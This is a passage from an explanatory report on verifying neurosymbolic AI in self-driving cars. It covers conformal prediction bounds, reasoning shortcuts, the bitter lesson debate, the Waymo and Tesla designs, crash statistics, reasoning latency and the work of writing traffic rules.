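A single network usually can't represent this doubt, because most systems treat the symbols as independent. Suppose the task is again whether two bits differ, and the images show a 1 and a 0. To reflect the possible swap, the network should give a probability of 0.5 each to "1, 0" and "0, 1". With independent symbols, it would have to give each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1, which also puts 0.25 on "1, 1" and makes the answer uncertain. Training penalises that uncertainty, so according to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic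 inference* (2026), the network settles on one of the possible meanings without any evidence for it. The overview describes a newer method, NeSyDM, that drops the independence assumption and needs only one network.

### Bounding the errors that remain

A network whose symbols mean what the proof assumes still makes errors. Split conformal prediction uses a sample of these errors to set a limit on the next one, without assuming anything about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

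Suppose the car's network estimates the distance to a stop sign, and engineers want a limit on how much it overestimates. They proceed as follows:

1. They measure the error in 99 approaches that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They choose an allowance, say 5%, and take the error in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95. Suppose it is 5 metres.

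The next error will then be at most 5 metres with a probability of at least 95%. The next approach and the other 99 make 100 cases. If these are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if it ranks 96th or higher. The chance of that is 5 in 100, and ties can only lower it.

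With n calibration cases and an allowance of α, engineers take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that position exceeds n, there is no useful limit, so an allowance of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 cases. By the 3/N rule, ordinary testing would need about 30,000 cases to support the same rate at 95% confidence, but this is a stronger claim. The conformal guarantee is only an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 99 could easily give a limit that holds 92% or 98% of the time.

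The 5-metre limit can serve as a perception contract for the planner. For symbols, the same method gives a set of possible labels, such as "stop sign or red advertisement". A cautious planner would brake if any label in the set required it. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, construct such sets for the symbols and the final answer, and use the rules to remove combinations that contradict each other.

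One of their experiments used the task with only even or only odd pairs of digits and a system trained without digit labels. The system's best guess at the two digits was right 13% of the time. With a 10% error allowance, the conformal set for the digits grew to all 100 possible pairs, so it ruled nothing out. Using the rules reduced the set to about 12 pairs, which contained the right one 90% of the time. Conformal prediction can therefore show that a network's symbols are bad, but the calibration cases need correct symbol labels, which the training data lacked.

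In a test on chest X-rays, removing combinations cut the average set from 5.3 combinations to 2.9, but it also lowered the share of sets containing the right combination from 91% to 83%. That is still above the 80% the method guarantees when it allows 10% error each for symbols and answers.

More symbols also require more calibration cases. To get all 21 driving symbols right with 95% probability, engineers can divide the 5% allowed chance of error equally among them. Each symbol then has an allowed chance of error of 1 in 420 and needs at least 419 calibration cases. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this division.

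### What the average leaves out

A 95% guarantee can hide a dangerous condition, as the models that averaged over ice or darkness did. If 4% of approaches are in snow, and the limit fails in all of those but only 1% of the rest, it fails in just under 5% of approaches overall and the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee also covers only one new case rather than a whole journey. Over ten stop signs, the chance of at least one excessive error could be as high as 50%, and would be about 40% if the errors were independent. To keep that chance to at most 5%, engineers could allow 0.5% for each sign, which takes at least 199 calibration cases. The car also makes many closely related estimates during each approach to a sign. Engineers can record the largest error in each calibration approach, so that the limit applies to the whole approach.

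Using the limit can change the conditions. A planner that allows for 5 metres of error brakes earlier, so the camera sees the sign from different distances and at different speeds than it did during calibration. The new cases may then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the engineers would have to calibrate again with the new planner.

Distribution shift, a change in the conditions a system meets, breaks the same assumption. If 10% of future approaches happen in conditions absent from calibration, the guarantee falls from 95% to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, because nothing limits the errors in the new conditions. If the car moves permanently to a country with different signs, there is no guarantee. Bortolotti and colleagues mention extensions of conformal prediction for some kinds of shift, but these require engineers to know something about how the conditions have changed.

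### Separate bounds and signs of change

One improvement is to let the bound depend on the situation. Zheng and colleagues cite recent work on such state-dependent bounds in their agenda for cars, drones and robots, and suggest including them in the specification of a perception component's output.

Suppose the 95th smallest error is 9 metres among 99 estimates of about 80 metres, and 1 metre among 99 estimates of about 15 metres. If the car needs 14 metres to stop, a planner that used the 9-metre bound everywhere would brake when the estimate reached 23 metres. With separate bounds, it could wait until 15 metres. The rank argument applies within each group, so each bound holds with 95% probability for cases in its group. The car doesn't know the true distance, so it has to choose the group from something it can observe, such as the estimated distance or the temperature. Each group also needs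 its own calibration cases, so a bound for snow requires at least 19 approaches in snow, even at a 5% allowance.

The car needs a way to notice when conditions change in ways nobody anticipated. In the agenda on robots and vehicles, Zheng and colleagues recommend monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs and rising uncertainty. They report no experiments on how well such monitors detect a shift. The guard on TaxiNet made its heading estimates only slightly more accurate.

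Another option is to count how often the limit fails. Once the car reaches a stop line, it can work out how far away the line was earlier and check its estimates. About 5 failures in 100 approaches would be normal. If the approaches are independent, the probability of 20 or more failures by chance is less than 1 in 1,000, so 20 failures would almost certainly mean the conditions had changed. But by then the car would already have made 20 bad estimates.

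None of these monitors would have saved the pedestrian in front of the ambulance, because only the rule had changed. The images were of the usual kind, and the network's confidence was as high as before.

### Do explicit symbols expose the error or hide it?

Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, argue that explicit symbols make a robot's behaviour auditable. Their example robot drives screws into car parts and stores each fact with its source and a confidence score. A vision model supplies the screw's thread size with a confidence of 0.70, while the hole's size comes from the design files and is treated as certain. The planner can block actions that rely on doubtful facts, and an inspector can trace the limit on tightening force to a table entry for the part's material. They propose this design but haven't tested it.

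On a sceptical reading, names like "pedestrian" make people trust symbols that nobody has checked. Marconato and colleagues concluded in 2023 that shortcuts cast doubt on whether existing neural-symbolic systems are trustworthy and interpretable. Confidence scores are a weak defence, because networks with shortcuts tend to be highly confident in the wrong symbols. In the ambulance, a stored fact such as "red light, camera, 0.95" would look like good evidence to an inspector even if the symbol were wrong.

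The driving experiment supports both sides. The system's symbols were poor even though its actions were about as good as those of the alternatives, so the problem could not be detected from the actions alone. But the researchers could measure it because the system, unlike an end-to-end network, had a symbol for each concept, which they could compare with labels. Explicit symbols therefore allow meanings to be checked, but only with labelled images. A proof that relies on a symbol should state how often that symbol was wrong and under what conditions.

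The check can take much less work than labelling the training data. A consistent swap like the ambulance's would show up in the first labelled photograph of a pedestrian with no traffic light nearby. Rarer confusions need larger samples, and engineers should repeat the check whenever a new rule depends on a distinction that no earlier rule used.

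## Does explicit structure cost too much performance?

If a single large network drives better without symbols, carmakers have little reason to add them, however useful they would be to engineers trying to verify the car.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, makes the classic argument that general methods will outperform those with built-in human knowledge. Sutton describes a pattern over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method overtakes the system by using more computation. In 1997, for example, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.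 He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while building in knowledge takes up researchers' time and tends to make a method harder to scale.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people designed the standard image-recognition network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose the training data and write the labels, so in his view their knowledge has moved to a different part of the work. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* adds that a chess program can generate its own data by playing, whereas language models need text that people wrote. It quotes a later interview in which Sutton was unsure whether language models are an example of the lesson.

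There is also evidence that some built-in structure keeps its value as systems grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Networks with this symmetry built in kept their advantage at larger scales, although Sutton had listed symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. But this result may not apply to traffic rules, which, unlike the symmetry, have many exceptions.

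The winning chess and Go programs also kept one kind of explicit structure, the rules of the game. Their programmers supplied these rules, and ordinary code determined which moves were legal. The programs did without human advice about which legal moves were good. Sutton's history is therefore a strong argument against writing a driving strategy by hand, but a much weaker one against using explicit limits to check a strategy that a network has learned.

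### What the driverless-car companies build

Automated driving is a good test because companies with different designs now carry passengers. Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. According to 42how's *End-to-End*, Tesla's January 2024 software release replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving with one network trained on millions of video clips.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), explained this choice in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. One reason is that separate modules lose information when they pass results to each other. Suppose the network in the stop-sign car assigns a 40% probability to a sign ahead, but reports the symbol only above 50%. The planner receives no symbol, so the car keeps its speed, whereas an end-to-end network could start to slow it down. Passing on the probability would fix this case, but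 engineers can't anticipate every useful detail. In Elluswamy's example, a Tesla waited for some chickens to cross the road, and the clue to their intentions was how their legs moved.

The other reason is that human judgement is hard to write as rules. Drivers should stay out of the oncoming lane and avoid deep puddles. But when a deep puddle fills their lane, the right choice depends on how far they can see and whether anyone is coming.

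Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, keeps more structure. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The second is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. The third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, but the model also produces explicit representations of objects and their attributes, and a map of the road. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path.

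Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the industry's older designs made of many small modules as "modular spaghetti", but also rejects using a single network to turn pixels into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says the company tried purely end-to-end systems, but they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Neither piece gives figures from those trials. Axios also notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with years of test data.

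The two designs have become more alike than the companies' marketing suggests. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has. Waymo trains its system's three parts together this way. Wayve, a British company that also promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. In a June talk, Elluswamy (2026) said that Tesla's network can also produce outputs for vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, which engineers use to find out why it made a mistake.

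For verification, the main question is whether anything depends on these explicit outputs. In the design Elluswamy describes, the network produces them alongside the driving command, so it could report a red light and still accelerate. He mentions no rule in the talk that would stop it. Waymo's validation layer can reject a path, which makes the design resemble the Simplex architecture. But Waymo says the layer is "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning, and neither of its statements mentions a proof that the layer works.

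Neither company uses the design of the stop-sign car, in which the rules receive only symbols and decide when to brake. Both use learned numbers to carry the information that matters for driving. This suggests that forcing every decision through human-defined symbols reduces performance. It doesn't show that using such symbols to check decisions does too, since Waymo does so in a commercial service.

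### What the crash figures can show

Both companies say that their cars are safer than human drivers, but they measure different things.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | More than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries | Twice as safe as manual driving |
| Distance | More than 100 million miles | More than 10 billion miles |
| Person responsible for driving | None | A driver who supervises the software |
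| Comparison | Human drivers | Teslas driven manually with active safety features |
| Main sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |

Tesla's figure measures the software and its driver together. Suppose the software alone would cause a collision every 50,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevents 19 out of 20. Tesla would then record one collision per million miles. Tesla also runs taxis without drivers in Austin, Houston and Dallas, but Elluswamy gives no crash rate for them.

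Drivers also choose when to turn the software on. Suppose people driving manually have 1 collision per million miles in good weather and 4 in bad, and drive a fifth of their miles in bad weather. Their average is 1.6. If drivers use the software only in good weather and it is as safe as they are, it will average 1 and appear 1.6 times safer. Elluswamy says the improvement holds both on and off highways, which rules out differences in highway use as the explanation, but not differences in weather or traffic.

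Waymo's figure is easier to interpret because no driver can step in, though it depends on a fair comparison with human drivers on the same streets. Serious injuries are common enough for 100 million miles to reveal a large difference, but deaths are rarer. At the human rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about two deaths in 200 million miles, and a car as safe as a human driver would have about an 11% chance of recording none.

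Even perfect crash figures would not show which design is better, because Waymo's cars also have more sensors and detailed maps. A fair test would use the same cars, sensors, training data and roads, and change only the explicit structure. Waymo says it has tried both designs, so it may have such results. If it published them, outsiders would learn more than they can from either company's safety record.

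### Accuracy on the same task

Controlled comparisons are easier on small tasks, and the results are mixed. In the driving experiment on reasoning shortcuts, training a network with symbol labels made its choice of action about 3 points worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a study in which logical rules improved object detection by up to 3.95% when only 20% of the data had labels. Rules can supply some of the information missing labels would have given, so this advantage may shrink as labelled data grows, as Sutton would predict.

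Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *REASON* that language models combined with symbolic reasoning were consistently more accurate on reasoning tasks than language models of similar size alone. Small combined systems matched or beat much larger models. However, the symbolic part also takes time to run, so model size doesn't fully measure the computation a combined system needs.

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of system that both pass symbols to an explicit program. In one, a small network learned from correct final answers to produce the symbols for a single task. In the other, a large general-purpose model produced them from a written prompt, without further training.

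| Task | More accurate system | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | Specially trained | 11 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | Specially trained | 25 |
| Naming a plant from a leaf | Specially trained | 31 |
| Working out family relations from a text | Prompted | 39 |
| Answering questions about pictured objects | Prompted | 15 |

The prompted systems improved as the models grew, and the largest models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The prompted systems were also less affected by small changes to the input. Adding 3% noise to the images of handwritten arithmetic lowered the trained system's score by 21 points and the prompted system's by 6.

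Some of the trained systems' accuracy also came from wrong symbols. Stein and colleagues found that the trained system had the right symbols for only 16% of the leaves that it named correctly and the prompted system got wrong. It sometimes reported a finely toothed edge that most people could not see in the photograph, because the program could only reach the right plant with that feature. Such answers raise accuracy but are useless for verification.

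A version of the bitter lesson applies here, but only to the neural half of the system, where large general models are replacing the small networks that researchers trained to produce symbols. Both kinds of system keep the explicit program, so the results give no reason to remove it.

### The time that reasoning takes

Manginas and colleagues compiled two driving rules into a circuit that needs only a handful of additions and multiplications, so checking the rules takes almost no time compared with running a network. Delays become serious when a system has to search through many possible conclusions.

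Wan and colleagues measured six systems that combine neural networks with logical or probabilistic reasoning, and found that the reasoning took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, it took 64% of the time but did 19% of the arithmetic. The graphics processors that run most AI are fast when they apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers. Logical search follows different branches and reads from scattered places in memory, so much of the processor sits idle. In the tests, matrix multiplication kept 98% of the arithmetic units busy, compared with 29% for logic. One system for editing text under constraints took more than five minutes per task on a desktop graphics processor.

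Wan and colleagues designed a chip for this kind of reasoning. In simulation, it completed tasks in 0.8 seconds and was 12 times as fast as a desktop graphics processor and 50 times as fast as a small one made for robots. These figures are hard to reconcile with the measurements above. The neural part of AlphaGeometry took 36% of the time, so even if the reasoning took no time, the whole system would be only about 2.8 times as fast (1 / 0.36). The larger figures must therefore either depend on a much faster neural part too or mainly describe the reasoning.

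The method also saves memory by deleting unlikely paths from probabilistic calculations. Accuracy fell by no more than about a point in the tests, but in a car, a deleted path might be one that includes a pedestrian. A proof about the original calculation also wouldn't automatically cover the shortened one.

Even in 0.8 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres, before it begins the 14 metres or so of braking it needs on a dry road. Elluswamy counts predictable timing as an advantage of neural networks, and it is one compared with an open-ended search. But a compiled circuit is equally predictable, because it performs the same operations every time. Engineers can do the slow search in advance and install only the resulting circuit. Large networks can also be too slow. Waymo says vision-language models cannot control a car in real time, so it runs a faster network beside one.

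### The work of writing and maintaining rules

For cars, the labour required may be the largest of the three drawbacks. Manas and colleagues call it "daunting" to encode the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keep it up to date. Most research covers only a part, such as motorway driving. German law requires a "sufficient" distance from the car in front. To turn this into a formula, researchers had to work with legal experts and study court decisions and the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Rules also have exceptions, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle. In their design for autonomous machines, Zheng and colleagues say that engineers usually have to write the connections between a network's outputs and the rules by hand.

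A learned system spreads its development cost across more customers and countries. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company wants one network that it can quickly adapt to each customer's needs. Elluswamy says Tesla's software could drive in China when it launched there, although the company had not trained it on any Chinese data. But a network that drives skilfully could still get the local law wrong. For example, a right turn on a red light is legal in most American states and illegal in some countries.

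Brooks's point about hidden labour applies here too, because a company that writes no rules still has to decide what good driving is when it selects examples and judges the results. Tesla has to pick out rare and useful scenes from a fleet that can record 500 years of driving every day, and Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem. Waymo built a simulator and an AI critic to find bad driving.

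Engineers can save a lot of work by writing rules that limit the network's decisions rather than replace them. In the puddle example, a rule only needs to define when it is safe to use the oncoming lane. Suppose going round the puddle takes 5 seconds at 30 km/h, and oncoming traffic travels at up to 50 km/h. The car covers 42 metres in that time and an oncoming car up to 69, so the rule could require a clear view of at least 111 metres, plus a margin. The network would decide everything else, including whether avoiding the puddle is worth the trouble.

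### Letting a large model write what is checked

Large models could also do much of the remaining work. A general model would write a program, plan or formula, and a separate tool would check it. AI already writes proofs about ordinary software this way. Stein and colleagues see choosing symbols and programs automatically as the main unsolved problem for systems like theirs.

How much a check hurts performance depends largely on when it runs. Suppose a model writes the stop-sign car's braking program during development. A verifier can take a week to prove that the program leaves enough room to stop for every speed and reported distance in a given range. The car then runs only the finished program, so the proof causes no delay on the road. If a model instead proposes a new path ten times a second, each check has to finish within a tenth of a second, and the car needs a safe alternative whenever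 a check fails. Checks on the road can also make the car complete its task less often, as run-time checks can for software agents.

In the first case, the verifier has established a property of the program for every input in the range. In the second, it has established only that one path stays within the limits, given the objects the network reported. Neither check verifies those reports or the model that wrote the program or the path. An engineer could replace that model with a better one and keep the same checker, so this approach can benefit from the progress in general methods that Sutton describes.

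Formulas that a model writes from legal texts are harder to check because the original is in ordinary language. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions, and that nobody has found a way to ensure that the models always interpret the texts correctly. They describe a safer alternative in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted form of English, and a program translates it into logic in a fixed way. A language model could draft these sentences for the experts to correct. The experts would then review a sentence such as "the vehicle stops within 3 metres before the line" instead of a page of logic, but they would still have to notice anything the draft left out, such as the duty to give way.
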